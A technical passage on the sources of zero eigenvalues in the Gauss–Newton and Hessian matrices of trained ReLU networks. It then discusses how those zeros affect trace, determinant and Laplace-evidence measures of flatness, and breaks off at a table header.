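In small ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits, most exact zero eigenvalues of the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ come from hidden units that are inactive on some or all of the images. Rescaling symmetries account for only 5 to 6 percent of the zero eigenvalues. Lanzillotta and Hofmann found this by computing the null directions of trained networks one layer at a time and working out why each group leaves the outputs unchanged.

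Their main network is the 67,210-parameter network whose selective units came up earlier. It has three hidden layers of 128 units and takes MNIST images compressed to 256 numbers each. They trained it from three random starting points on all 60,000 training images for 500 epochs (passes through the data). They then computed the output Jacobian on a fixed set of 10,000 training images and counted a direction as null if its singular value was less than $10^{-9}$ times the largest.

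### Why a change to one layer can have no effect

A layer's kernel consists of the null directions that change only that layer's parameters. Suppose the layer has $h$ units with $k$ incoming parameters each, including the bias. For image $i$, let $u_i$ be the layer's input with a constant 1 appended, and let $D_i$ be the $C\times h$ matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the units' weighted sums. Adding a small matrix $A$ to the layer's parameters changes the outputs on image $i$ by $D_iAu_i$ to first order. This can be zero on every image for three reasons:

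- **Feature-null:** $Au_i=0$ for every image, so the units' weighted sums do not change.
- **Downstream-null:** the weighted sums change, but every $D_j$ maps every change $Au_i$ to zero.
- **Co-occurrence:** some $D_j$ would pass on a change $Au_i$, but only when $i$ and $j$ are different images.

Let $r$ be the dimension of the space that the inputs $u_i$ span, let $s$ be the dimension of the space that the rows of all the $D_i$ span, and let $J_\ell$ be the layer's part of the output Jacobian. Then

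$$\dim(\text{kernel}) = h(k-r) + r(h-s) + (rs-\operatorname{rank}J_\ell).$$

The terms count the three groups in order, without double-counting. The last term is zero in a linear network, because $D_i$ is then the same for every image.

For example, let $f(x)=\max(0,1-2x)+\max(0,2x-1)$, with training inputs $0$ and $1$. Only the first unit is active at $x=0$, and only the second at $x=1$. The four incoming parameters therefore affect the training outputs only through the first unit's bias and the sum of the second unit's weight and bias. Here $h=k=r=s=2$ and $\operatorname{rank}J_\ell=2$, so the formula gives $0+0+2$. Both null directions are data-induced co-occurrence directions. Adding a training example at $x=0.25$ would remove one, and adding one at $x=2$ would remove the other.

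### Dead units and selective units

The second hidden layer has 16,512 parameters and no feature-null directions. The table gives the rest of its kernel for the three training runs, when the training error had fallen to 0.1 percent and again at epoch 500. A unit is dead if it is inactive on all 10,000 images.

| Stage | Kernel | Downstream-null | Co-occurrence | Dead units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
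| 0.1% error | 2,691 | 258 | 2,433 | 2 |
| 0.1% error | 3,711 | 774 | 2,937 | 6 |
| 0.1% error | 4,256 | 387 | 3,869 | 3 |
| Epoch 500 | 9,583 | 5,418 | 4,165 | 42 |
| Epoch 500 | 10,543 | 6,321 | 4,222 | 48 |
| Epoch 500 | 10,936 | 6,708 | 4,228 | 52 |

Co-occurrence directions make up 76 to 91 percent of this kernel at 0.1 percent error and shortly afterwards, when the network nearly interpolates. By epoch 500 their share has fallen to 39 to 43 percent, even though their number has grown, because many more units have died.

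Dead units explain almost all the downstream-null directions. Each has 129 incoming parameters, none of which affects the outputs on these images, so 42 dead units give $42\cdot129=5{,}418$ such directions. Dead units also explain most of the third layer's kernel at epoch 500. In the first run, the 42 dead units below it give $42\cdot128=5{,}376$ feature-null directions. Its own 78 dead units add $78\cdot87=6{,}786$ downstream-null directions, because the inputs from below span only $129-42=87$ dimensions. That leaves 2,534 of the layer's 14,696 null directions to be explained by co-occurrence.

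The co-occurrence directions come mainly from selective units. A change to such a unit's incoming weights is null if it is orthogonal to the layer's inputs on the images that activate the unit. Lanzillotta and Hofmann found that, at 0.1 percent error and near interpolation, selective units account for 99.8 to 100 percent of the co-occurrence directions in the second layer and 92.7 to 100 percent in the third.

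To test whether it also matters which images activate a unit, they shuffled the matrices $D_i$ among the images in one network, so that each unit was active on the same number of images as before, but the images were chosen at random. In the second layer, almost all the co-occurrence directions remained, which suggests that they arise because too few images activate each unit. In the third layer at epoch 500, only about two thirds remained after a full shuffle, but almost all did when they shuffled only within each digit class, so the similarity of images in the same class also plays a part there.

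Leaky ReLU units respond weakly to negative inputs, so changing a unit's weights can affect the network's outputs even when the unit is inactive. Null directions are still possible if the weak responses of several units cancel in the outputs. In the third layer of one leaky network, 6,311 directions were orthogonal to the inputs on which each unit was active. Of these, 5,021 also met the cancellation condition, close to the measured kernel dimension of 5,036.

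### From single layers to the whole network

Null directions can also change several layers at once, as rescaling does. To count such directions, Lanzillotta and Hofmann computed the kernel of the full output Jacobian for networks with 64 units per hidden layer and 25,418 parameters, at 0.1 percent error.

| Network | Full kernel | Single-layer changes | Rescalings | In both | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
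| ReLU, run 1 | 3,221 | 3,036 | 192 | 25 | 18 |
| ReLU, run 2 | 3,283 | 3,102 | 192 | 17 | 6 |
| ReLU, run 3 | 3,824 | 3,621 | 192 | 36 | 47 |
| Leaky ReLU | 1,211 | 866 | 192 | 0 | 153 |

In the ReLU networks, combinations of single-layer changes cover 94.3 to 94.7 percent of the kernel. Adding the tangents of the 192 rescalings, one per hidden unit, leaves 0.18 to 1.23 percent unexplained. The leaky network has a much smaller kernel, and 13 percent of it remains unexplained.

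At epoch 500 they also compared the single-layer directions with the numerical kernels of the Hessian and of $G$, counting eigenvalues up to $10^{-14}$ in absolute value as zero. The single-layer directions covered essentially all of the Hessian's kernel but only 95 percent of $G$'s. Rescalings probably explain most of the difference. Their tangents are null directions of $G$, but they are guaranteed to be null directions of the Hessian only at a critical point, which these networks had not exactly reached.

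### An earlier classification

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, had already described several sources of null directions. They wanted to remove irrelevant parameters before reverse-engineering the algorithm that a network implements. They identified three sources:

| Source | Null directions | Place in the later decomposition |
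|---|---|---|
| A linear dependence among a layer's activations | One per unit in the next layer | Feature-null |
| A linear dependence among the gradients passed back to a layer | One per input to that layer | Downstream-null |
| A group of $m$ ReLU units active on exactly the same inputs | $m^2$, including $m$ rescalings | Changes to two layers at once |

The units in the last row switch on and off together, so they behave like a small linear layer on the data. We can therefore mix them with an invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the next layer. The count assumes that the units' incoming weights are linearly independent.

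Bushnaq and colleagues did not consider their 2024 list complete, and they expected exact cases to be rare in real networks. The later measurements found many exact linear dependences, mainly because of dead units. Synchronized units seem to matter much less. Their mixing directions change two layers together, so those that aren't rescalings should appear among the unexplained directions, and the three ReLU networks have only 18, 6 and 47 of these. The 2024 list omits selective units, which are the largest source in the second layer before many units die.

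### What happens when the network sees new inputs

Lanzillotta and Hofmann kept the trained network fixed, added 10,000 images to the original 10,000, and counted how many null directions disappeared. The ranges below cover all three runs and both kinds of added image (unused training images and test images).

| Stage | Removed from second layer | Removed from third layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% error | 16–32% | 4.7–11.4% |
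| Near interpolation | 16–27% | 3.9–10.0% |
| Epoch 500 | 3.7–6.2% | 1.0–2.9% |

At epoch 500, between 93.8 and 99.0 percent of each hidden layer's kernel survived doubling the data, but dead units made up most of the kernel then. When co-occurrence directions dominated the second layer's kernel, doubling the data removed up to a third of it. Even at epoch 500, the number of directions removed from the second layer's kernel was roughly 9 to 16 percent of the number of co-occurrence directions.

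If a zero eigenvalue survives doubling the sample, an overall shortage of training outputs didn't cause it, but a shortage for an individual unit still could have. For example, a unit with 129 incoming parameters that is active on 10 of the 10,000 images has at least 119 null directions. Doubling the sample would activate it on about ten more images, leaving about 109 null directions. Removing them all would take roughly 130,000 images of the same kind, and MNIST contains only 70,000.

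On the full training set of 60,000 images, dead and selective units alone still produced null directions numbering 55 percent of the second layer's parameter count at epoch 500. The dimension of the entire kernel on 10,000 images was 63 percent of that count, so using six times as many images removed at most about an eighth of the kernel.

Unfamiliar images generally removed no more of the kernel than new handwritten digits did. When Lanzillotta and Hofmann added 10,000 images of pure noise, on average 99.9 percent of the second layer's kernel and 98.9 percent of the third layer's remained. Photographs of house numbers left 98.4 and 97.2 percent, and new handwritten digits left 95.6 and 97.4 percent. Mixtures of digits and noise removed slightly more than pure noise did.

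One batch of noise is a weak test of whether these directions are null on every possible input. Noise images have similar average brightness and no strokes, so they may activate mostly the same units. Rare digits that activate a selective unit are a better test than random images that don't activate it.

Most null directions from selective units are probably data-induced, since these units respond to some images, and more varied inputs that activate them would usually show that moving along these directions changes the network's output. Some dead units may respond to images outside the sample. Others may be inactive on every possible input, which would make their zeros redundancy-induced, except for one per unit that comes from rescaling. The nested-space count could separate these two cases, but only with a wider range of synthetic inputs than noise images and house numbers.

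The first layer behaves differently. Its kernel disappeared entirely when the researchers used more images.

The training set also affects the kernel by changing the weights that the network learns. In one network trained on 1,000 images, the second and third layers each had 6,512 null directions on those images, exactly the minimum that the rank bound requires ($16{,}512-1{,}000\cdot10$). Networks trained on all 60,000 images had substantially larger hidden-layer kernels on the same 1,000 images, so a shortage of outputs on those images can't explain the whole kernel.

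### Do these results conflict with broken symmetries?

Kühn and Rosenow instead explain the near-zero bulk as eigenvalues that would be zero in a linear network and that the ReLU units raise slightly. We can compare the two explanations by counting eigenvalues in the network with 64 units per hidden layer. Without its ReLUs, the network would compute a linear map from 256 inputs to ten outputs, plus ten biases. This map has 2,570 adjustable numbers, so $G$ would have at least $25{,}418-2{,}570=22{,}848$ zero eigenvalues, or 90 percent of the total.

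The trained ReLU networks have between 3,221 and 3,824 exact zeros, or 13 to 15 percent of all eigenvalues, so about 19,000 of the linear network's zeros have become nonzero. But most eigenvalues are small. At epoch 500, 54 percent of $G$'s eigenvalues are at most $10^{-8}$ and 95 percent are at most $10^{-4}$. Dead and selective units explain the exact zeros, but broken symmetry could explain many of the small nonzero eigenvalues.

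The reference spaces in the two papers also differ greatly in size. Kühn and Rosenow's space for their CIFAR-10 network contains 99.8 percent of all parameter directions, while the space of single-layer null directions contains only 14 to 18 percent in the digit networks at epoch 500. The smaller space's near-total coverage of the Hessian's kernel is therefore much stronger evidence.

The accounts disagree about what a ReLU does to the linear network's zeros. In the two-layer model of Kühn and Rosenow, only the rescaling zeros remain exactly zero. That model has Gaussian inputs and no biases, so every hidden unit is active on half of all inputs and none is dead or selective. The trained digit networks have 17 to 20 times as many exact zeros as rescalings. Treating ReLU as a weak perturbation of a linear network misses the main cause of these additional zeros, which is that changes to an inactive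 unit's incoming weights have no effect on the output. We don't know how common such zeros are in the CIFAR-10 network, because Kühn and Rosenow computed only its 5,000 largest eigenvalues.

The explanations are harder to tell apart in networks with GELU units, where Lanzillotta and Hofmann found no clearly separated exact kernel but many directions with very small effects on the outputs. Near-linearity could produce such directions, but so could units whose slope is almost zero on most images. A useful test would be to predict the sizes of the small eigenvalues from each explanation and compare both predictions with the measured values on the same network.

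### Other architectures and larger networks

The size of the kernel varies widely even among small networks. At epoch 500, null directions made up 6.7 percent of the second layer's parameters with 32 units per layer and 87.9 percent with 256. With 128 units per layer, the share fell from 79.9 percent in a network with two hidden layers to zero in one with five. Batch normalization also made the kernels much smaller. In a small convolutional network, selective channels accounted for 93 to 99 percent of the null directions in the last convolutional layer.

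Lanzillotta and Hofmann also examined the final layers of two larger image classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, on 10,000 aerial photographs in 45 classes. The full kernels were too large to compute, so they searched only for particular kinds of null direction.

ResNet-50, a convolutional network, had 10,171 such directions, all from five rarely active channels in one layer. Each channel has 4,608 incoming weights, and one channel was active at only 992 image positions, which left $4{,}608-992=3{,}616$ null directions. In all five channels, the rank was equal or almost equal to the number of active positions, so the null directions come from a shortage of data. If another 10,000 images activated the channels equally often and supplied independent inputs, only about 4,600 of the directions would remain.

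The vision transformer has 6,190 exact null directions, all due to layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. Adding the same number to every activation before normalization has no effect. After normalization, the activations satisfy a fixed linear relation, so each unit in the next layer has one null direction. Neither effect depends on the data, so these zeros are symmetry-induced.

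These directions are a tiny part of the kernels. The ResNet layer has 2,359,296 parameters, but 10,000 images and 45 classes give only 450,000 outputs. By the rank bound, there are at least 1,909,296 null directions in that layer, and the selective channels account for about half a percent of that number. It is unknown how many of the others come from symmetry, redundancy or too little data.

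## What zero eigenvalues do to the trace

The trace of the Hessian is the sum of its eigenvalues, so a zero eigenvalue adds nothing to it. Many researchers use the trace to measure flatness because, if every parameter changes randomly and independently with standard deviation $s$, the loss at a minimum rises by about $\tfrac12s^2\operatorname{Tr}H$ on average. The source of the zeros still matters when interpreting the trace. A symmetry or a redundant unit lets us change the trace without changing the network's function. A shortage of data can make the trace far too small at parameters fitted to that data, but it does not bias the trace at parameters chosen in advance.

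In ReLU networks, $H$ and $G$ have the same trace on any finite dataset with no input on a kink. As long as no unit switches on or off, the output is linear in each single weight, so the diagonal of $R$ is zero. For example, when the target of the unit $a\max(0,wx)$ changed from 1 to 0, the eigenvalues went from $2$ and $0$ to $3$ and $-1$, but their sum stayed at 2. A positive trace therefore doesn't rule out a negative eigenvalue. *On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) points out that positive and negative eigenvalues at a saddle point can even cancel, which gives a trace of zero where the loss is not flat.

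### Rescaling changes the trace

For the same unit and the example $x=1$, $y=1$, every exact fit has $aw=1$, and the Hessian there has eigenvalues 0 and $a^2+w^2$. The trace is 2 at $a=w=1$ and 100.01 at $w=10$, $a=0.1$, although both settings compute the same function. Random weight changes with standard deviation 0.01 raise the loss by about 0.0001 on average at the first setting and 0.005 at the second.

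Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this effect to argue that flatness doesn't explain why networks generalize. Multiplying one layer's weights by $\alpha$ and dividing the next layer's by $\alpha$ divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by $\alpha^2$ and multiplies the second layer's block by $\alpha^2$. So for any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, there are other minima that compute the same function but whose Hessians have an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue, and hence an arbitrarily large trace.

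They also gave a lower bound on how many eigenvalues can grow together. If the Hessian has rank $r$ and the smallest layer has $k$ weights, then for any chosen level, some rescaling makes at least $r-k$ eigenvalues exceed it. For the single unit, $r=k=1$, so the bound is zero, even though one eigenvalue can grow without limit.

Rescaling a ReLU unit can lower the trace only so far, because reducing the curvature of its incoming weights increases that of its outgoing weights. Normalized units have no such limit. With batch normalization, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by $c$ divides their part of the trace by $c^2$ and doesn't change the rest. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) shows that, in any model, a linear change of coordinates can give the trace any positive value without changing each eigenvalue's share of the total.

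Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, objects that rescaling also changes the gradient, yet gradient descent finds good solutions, and that practitioners don't rescale their networks during training. I think this is a fair defence of comparing networks trained in the same way, since training may reach similar points on their orbits. It doesn't justify comparing networks trained with different optimizers or initial weight scales.

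### The smallest trace on an orbit

One repair is to compare the smallest trace on each orbit. Let $A$ be the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries for a unit's outgoing weights, and $B$ the sum for its incoming weights. Multiplying the incoming weights by $c$ and dividing the outgoing ones by $c$ makes the activation $c$ times larger, so $A$ becomes $c^2A$ and $B$ becomes $B/c^2$. The unit's part of the trace is then

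$$c^2A+\frac{B}{c^2}=\Big(c\sqrt A-\frac{\sqrt B}{c}\Big)^2+2\sqrt{AB}.$$

The square is zero when $c^2=\sqrt{B/A}$, so the minimum is $2\sqrt{AB}$. When $w=10$ and $a=0.1$, we have $A=100$ and $B=0.01$, so the minimum is 2, which is the value at $a=w=1$.

Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Minimum sharpness*, minimized the trace over rescalings of whole layers. For $D$ layers without biases, the result is

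$$D\Big(\prod_{d=1}^{D}\operatorname{Tr}H_d\Big)^{1/D},$$

where $H_d$ is the Hessian block of layer $d$. They computed the trace from first derivatives alone, which took 0.021 seconds on 1,000 examples, against 12.23 seconds for differentiating twice. When they shuffled a growing share of the labels in MNIST, this measure correlated with the gap between training and test accuracy.

Rescaling whole layers covers only part of the orbit, though. Let $f(x)=a_1\max(0,w_1x)+a_2\max(0,-w_2x)$ with a standard Gaussian input, an exact fit and all four weights equal to 1. The layer formula gives 2. Rescaling only the second unit to $w_2=10$, $a_2=0.1$ preserves the function but raises the result to 10.1. Minimizing over each unit's rescaling separately gives 2 in both cases. In deeper networks, the minimum over unit rescalings has no simple formula because most weights are outgoing for one unit and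 incoming for another. But the trace is a convex function of the logarithms of the rescaling factors, so standard methods can find its minimum.

Weight decay also selects a point on the orbit, because rescaling changes the penalty. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025) use this in *Flatness After All?* to answer Dinh and colleagues, arguing that with weight decay, good minima can't be arbitrarily sharp unless the model is arbitrarily confident in its mistakes.

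The point that minimizes the penalty need not have the smallest trace on its orbit. For example, a unit $a\max(0,w\cdot x)$ with 100 standard Gaussian inputs has an exact fit at $a\|w\|=1$. Its outgoing weight has curvature $A=\|w\|^2/2$, and its 100 incoming weights have total curvature $B=50a^2$. The penalty is smallest at $a=\|w\|=1$, where the trace is 50.5. The trace is smallest at $\|w\|^2=10$ and $a^2=0.1$, where it is 10.

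### Few examples do not change the expected trace

The Gauss–Newton matrix is an average over examples, and so is its trace:

$$\operatorname{Tr}G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\operatorname{Tr}\big(J_i^\top A_iJ_i\big).$$

If we choose $\theta$ without looking at the sample, every term has the population trace of $G$ as its expected value, so the expected trace is correct for any $n$, even a single example. But when $n$ is small, the rank bound forces some eigenvalues to be zero, so the same expected total comes from fewer, larger eigenvalues.

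The table shows this for a linear model with 100 standard Gaussian inputs and squared loss. On the population, all 100 eigenvalues equal 1.

| Examples | Zero eigenvalues | Average nonzero eigenvalue | Typical largest eigenvalue | Expected trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 16 | 100 |
| 50 | 50 | 2 | 5.5 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 1.7 | 100 |

The trace varies from sample to sample, but not by much. With ten examples, its standard deviation is about 4.5.

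Granziol, Zohren and Roberts (2020), in *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size*, found the same inflation of large eigenvalues in practical networks. When an eigenvalue of the full-data Hessian clearly exceeds the sampling noise, the corresponding eigenvalue on a small batch is larger by an amount inversely proportional to the batch size. They confirmed this for VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-100. Small samples therefore bias the largest eigenvalue upward but do not bias the trace.

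The same reasoning applies to the Fisher information matrix, which *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) estimated from 1,500 images. The small sample limits the rank of the estimate but does not bias its trace if the images were not used in training.

Narrow data, by contrast, lower the trace. If the source of the linear model's data always sets 50 of the 100 inputs to zero, the population trace is 50, and samples of any size will give about 50. If all 100 inputs varied, the trace would be 100.

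### Training on the sample breaks the identity

Trained parameters depend on the training sample, so the argument no longer applies to them. This dependence doesn't matter for a linear model with squared loss, because $G$ does not depend on $\theta$. Under cross-entropy, however, $G$ contains the factor $q(1-q)$, which training reduces especially on the training inputs.

Suppose a two-class linear model has 100 standard Gaussian input features and ten training examples. Training ends at the shortest weight vector that gives each example a score margin of 10. The trace is about 0.005 on the training examples. On new examples, the scores have a standard deviation of only about 3.4, so many predictions are uncertain and the trace is about 10. *Loss-Parameterized Fisher Width Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) therefore analyzes a fixed parameter on an independent sample separately from measurements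 on trained checkpoints.

*An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) derives the corresponding factor for a convolutional layer followed by averaging and softmax. The factor is the sum of $q(1-q)$ over the classes, where $q$ is the predicted probability of each class. It equals 0.9 when the network assigns equal probability to ten classes and approaches zero as the network becomes confident.

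A small trace can be a sign of overconfidence. Granziol trained logistic regression on 45,000 MNIST images for 1,000 epochs with three strengths of weight decay. The model has 7,850 parameters, so the trace of its Hessian is 7,850 times the mean eigenvalue.

| Weight decay | Validation accuracy | Mean eigenvalue | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.48% | 0.0132 | 104 |
| 0.0001 | 94.00% | 0.0153 | 120 |
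| 0.0005 | 94.08% | 0.0171 | 134 |

The model with the smallest trace had the lowest accuracy. Rescaling can't explain this, because logistic regression has no hidden units, and the penalty's curvature is too small to account for the increase. However, the accuracy differences are small, and the last step amounts to four of the 5,000 validation images. Granziol found the same pattern in several larger networks.

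Some researchers have tried to estimate the gap between training and test loss by dividing $\operatorname{Tr}C$ by $\operatorname{Tr}H$, where $C$ is the average outer product of each example's gradient with itself. Shoham and colleagues show why training data can't be used to estimate this ratio for an overfitted classifier. With two classes and a large margin $s$, the squared error in $C$ is about $e^{-2s}$ for a correct prediction and about 1 for a wrong one, while the factor in $H$ is about $e^{-s}$ for both. As $s$ increases, the ratio approaches zero on a training set with no mistakes but grows without limit on a population where some confident predictions are wrong.

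### Splitting a unit

If we replace a hidden unit with $m$ copies and give each copy $1/m$ of the outgoing weights, every copy has the original activation, so the outgoing part of the trace grows from $A$ to $mA$. Each copy's incoming weights act through outgoing weights that are $m$ times smaller, which divides their curvature by $m^2$. Summed over the $m$ copies, the incoming part falls from $B$ to $B/m$. With two copies, the outgoing part doubles and the incoming part halves.

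Sareen and colleagues derived this formula for networks at zero loss, and also a version for uneven splits. If the copies receive fractions $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_m$ of the outgoing weights, the incoming part becomes $B\sum_i\alpha_i^2$. The fractions must add up to 1, but some can be negative. For example, two copies with 10 and $-9$ times the original outgoing weights compute the same function as the original, but their incoming part is $181B$. Redundancy can therefore make the trace arbitrarily large, as rescaling can.

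Splitting a ReLU unit evenly into $m$ copies gives the same nonzero eigenvalues as multiplying its incoming weights by $\sqrt m$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\sqrt m$. If we treat $m$ as continuous, the smallest trace is again $2\sqrt{AB}$, at $m=\sqrt{B/A}$. We can split a tanh unit but not rescale it, so wider tanh networks can have traces that narrower ones computing the same function cannot.

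Their experiment with a two-unit teacher and three-unit students also tested these formulas. It used an activation for which splits and the other symmetries connect all the exact solutions. The predicted and measured traces agreed to within 0.03 percent, as did the pseudo-determinants (the products of the nonzero eigenvalues). In one trained student, two units had divided a teacher unit's outgoing weight of 10 into 6.62 and 3.38. For that split, the formula reduces the incoming part of the trace to 55 percent of its original size, compared with 50 percent for an even split. The agreement is good evidence for the formulas at zero loss, but it does not show which split a larger network will reach.

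Sareen and colleagues also argue that extra width improves conditioning, meaning the nonzero eigenvalues become more nearly equal and gradient descent converges faster. Splitting a unit evenly preserves the pseudo-determinant, the product of the nonzero eigenvalues, if the unit has as many incoming as outgoing weights and the original Hessian has no zero eigenvalues. A lower trace then reduces the arithmetic mean of the nonzero eigenvalues while their geometric mean stays the same. The ratio of the two means falls, so by that measure the nonzero eigenvalues are less spread out.

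In experiments with fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks, the largest eigenvalue was smaller in wider students, and so was the condition number (the ratio of the largest to the smallest positive eigenvalue). Wider fully connected and convolutional students also converged in fewer steps. But the researchers used only the 100 largest eigenvalues, or 50 for transformers. These cover a smaller share of the spectrum in a wider network, so the condition number may have fallen partly because the calculation left out more of the small eigenvalues.

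The requirement of equal numbers of incoming and outgoing weights also matters. The unit with 100 Gaussian inputs, one output and $a=\|w\|=1$ has 100 nonzero eigenvalues however many equal copies we make:

| Copies | Parameters | Trace | Largest eigenvalue | Smallest nonzero eigenvalue | Trace per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 50.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 202 | 26 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
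| 10 | 1,010 | 10 | 5.05 | 0.05 | 0.0099 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 50.5 | 50 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The trace is lowest with ten copies, but the condition number has risen from 2 to 101, so a lower trace does not imply better conditioning in this case.

### Dividing by the number of parameters

The average eigenvalue, which is the trace divided by the number of parameters, can be misleading when we compare networks of different sizes, because zero eigenvalues shrink it without changing the trace. The first and last networks in the table compute the same function and have the same trace, but their averages differ by a factor of 100, only because the extra copies add 9,999 zero eigenvalues. Units whose weights are all zero also add parameters but no curvature, so by adding enough of them we can make the average for any network as small as we like.

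The average also falls in wide networks without deliberate copying. *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) finds that, in networks with random weights, most eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix approach zero as width grows. The number of eigenvalues above any fixed level grows at most in proportion to the width, while the number of parameters grows with the square of the width. A comparison based on the average would therefore favour wide networks even before training.

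Sareen and colleagues divide the trace by the number of positive eigenvalues instead of the number of parameters. This gives 0.505 for both the first and the last network in the table, but it fails when data are scarce. For the linear model with 100 inputs, the average nonzero eigenvalue is 10 with ten examples and 1 with a thousand, whereas the trace per parameter has an expected value of 1 in both cases.

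Dividing by $\rho$, the rank of the output Jacobian over all possible inputs, avoids both problems in these examples because $\rho$ is 100 in all of them. But it doesn't remove the effect of rescaling. The two-weight ReLU unit has $\rho=1$ all along its orbit, so the trace divided by $\rho$ is still 2 at $w=1$ and 100.01 at $w=10$.

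## What zero eigenvalues do to the determinant and to model evidence

Near a minimum where all eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive, the region where the loss exceeds its minimum by less than $\epsilon$ has a volume proportional to $\epsilon^{p/2}/\sqrt{\det H}$. Bayesian model comparison uses the same factor of $1/\sqrt{\det H}$. A single zero eigenvalue makes the determinant zero, so this factor becomes infinite. The correct volume depends on where each zero comes from, but the usual fixes treat all zeros alike.

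### The pseudo-determinant and the damped determinant

The pseudo-determinant omits the zeros from the product. The damped determinant keeps them but first adds a small positive number $\alpha$ to every eigenvalue:

$$\log\det(G+\alpha I)=\sum_i\log(\lambda_i+\alpha).$$

Each zero adds $\log\alpha$ to this sum, whatever its source. If two solutions have the same number of zeros, these terms cancel in the comparison. Otherwise, the choice of $\alpha$ can decide which solution looks flatter. Suppose solution A has eigenvalues 100, 100 and 0, and solution B has eigenvalues 1, 1 and 1.

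| Measure | A | B | Flatter solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinant | 0 | 1 | A |
| Pseudo-determinant | 10,000 | 1 | B |
| Damped, $\alpha=10^{-2}$ | 100 | 1.03 | B |
| Damped, $\alpha=10^{-6}$ | 0.01 | 1.00 | A |

The ranking changes at about $\alpha=10^{-4}$. Unused units have a similar effect. A hidden unit with 100 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, all zero, adds 101 zero eigenvalues. At $\alpha=10^{-4}$, adding this unit lowers the damped log-determinant by 930 without changing the network's function.

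The pseudo-determinant needs no $\alpha$, but it jumps when a zero eigenvalue becomes nonzero. Suppose a linear model has training inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,\epsilon)$. Ignoring the factor $1/n$, the pseudo-determinant is 1 at $\epsilon=0$ and $10^{-6}$ at $\epsilon=0.001$. The model looks a million times flatter because the data now constrain one more direction.

In practice, the pseudo-determinant also depends on the cutoff below which eigenvalues are treated as zero. In the recurrent networks that Huang and colleagues measured, about 2,700 eigenvalues lie between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-3}$ times the largest. With the largest eigenvalue scaled to 1, including these 2,700 lowers the log of the pseudo-determinant by between 19,000 and 44,000.

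### The Laplace approximation to model evidence

The evidence for a model is the probability of the training data under that model, averaged over a prior distribution on the parameters. Bayesians use it to compare architectures and to choose the strength of the prior without a validation set. For a neural network, this average is an integral over all $p$ parameters and is too hard to compute directly.

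The Laplace approximation replaces the integrand with a Gaussian centred at its peak $\hat\theta$. The standard formula for the log evidence, which *Automatic Laplace Collapsed Sampling* (2026) derives, contains $-\tfrac12\log\det$ of the Hessian of the negative log posterior. If the prior is Gaussian with precision $\alpha$ (variance $1/\alpha$) and the loss is the average negative log-likelihood, this Hessian is $nH+\alpha I$. Most software replaces $H$ with $G$.

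The prior's own normalizing constant contributes $\tfrac p2\log\alpha$. Combining it with the determinant gives

$$\log Z\approx\log p(\text{data}\mid\hat\theta)-\frac\alpha2\|\hat\theta\|^2-\frac12\sum_i\log\Big(1+\frac{n\lambda_i}{\alpha}\Big).$$

Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022) write the determinant in this form in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, allowing a separate precision for each parameter. A zero eigenvalue now adds zero to the sum, so the unused unit no longer changes the result. This solves the problem of counting zeros, but the formula still assumes that the posterior along every null direction is a Gaussian with the prior's width, and whether this is true depends on the source of the zero.

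### Integrating along a symmetry orbit

The rescalable ReLU unit $f(x)=a\max(0,wx)$ is simple enough to check the formula exactly. Let all $n$ examples have $x=1$ and $y=1$ with noise variance 1, restrict $w$ to positive values, and give $a$ and $w$ independent standard normal priors. Relative to the likelihood of an exact fit, the evidence is

$$Z=\frac1{2\pi}\int_{w>0}\int e^{-n(aw-1)^2/2}\,e^{-(a^2+w^2)/2}\,da\,dw.$$

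Change coordinates to $u=aw$, which determines the function, and $t=\log w$, which gives the position on the orbit. Since $a=ue^{-t}$ and $w=e^t$, the area factor is $e^{-t}\cdot e^t=1$, so $da\,dw=du\,dt$. For large $n$, the integral over $u$ concentrates at $u=1$ and contributes $\sqrt{2\pi/n}$. The integral over the orbit is then

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-(e^{2t}+e^{-2t})/2}\,dt=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-\cosh 2t}\,dt=K_0(1)\approx0.421,$$

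where $K_0$ is a modified Bessel function. The evidence is therefore about $K_0(1)/\sqrt{2\pi n}\approx0.168/\sqrt n$.

The answer no longer contains the pseudo-determinant. At a point on the orbit, the total curvature across it is $n(a^2+w^2)$, so integrating across the orbit gives $\sqrt{2\pi/n}$ divided by $\sqrt{a^2+w^2}$. But a step $dt$ along the orbit has length $\sqrt{a^2+w^2}\,dt$, so the factors of $\sqrt{a^2+w^2}$ cancel. Where the valley is narrower, the same step $dt$ covers proportionally more distance. Using the pseudo-determinant at one point and ignoring the orbit's length gives an answer that depends on the chosen point.

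Only the prior makes the orbit's contribution finite. Without it, the integrand is 1 for every $t$ and the integral diverges.

The Laplace formulas give different answers. At $a=w=1$ the prior density is $e^{-1}/2\pi$, and $nG+I$ has eigenvalues $2n+1$ and $1$, so the Gauss–Newton estimate is $e^{-1}/\sqrt{2n+1}$. The full Hessian has to be evaluated at the posterior's peak, which the prior moves to $a=w=\sqrt{1-1/n}$. The fit is not exact there, and the residual term doubles the curvature along the orbit from 1 to 2, as weight decay did earlier. The other eigenvalue is $2n-2$.

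| Calculation | Evidence times $\sqrt n$, for large $n$ | Ratio to exact value |
|---|---|---|
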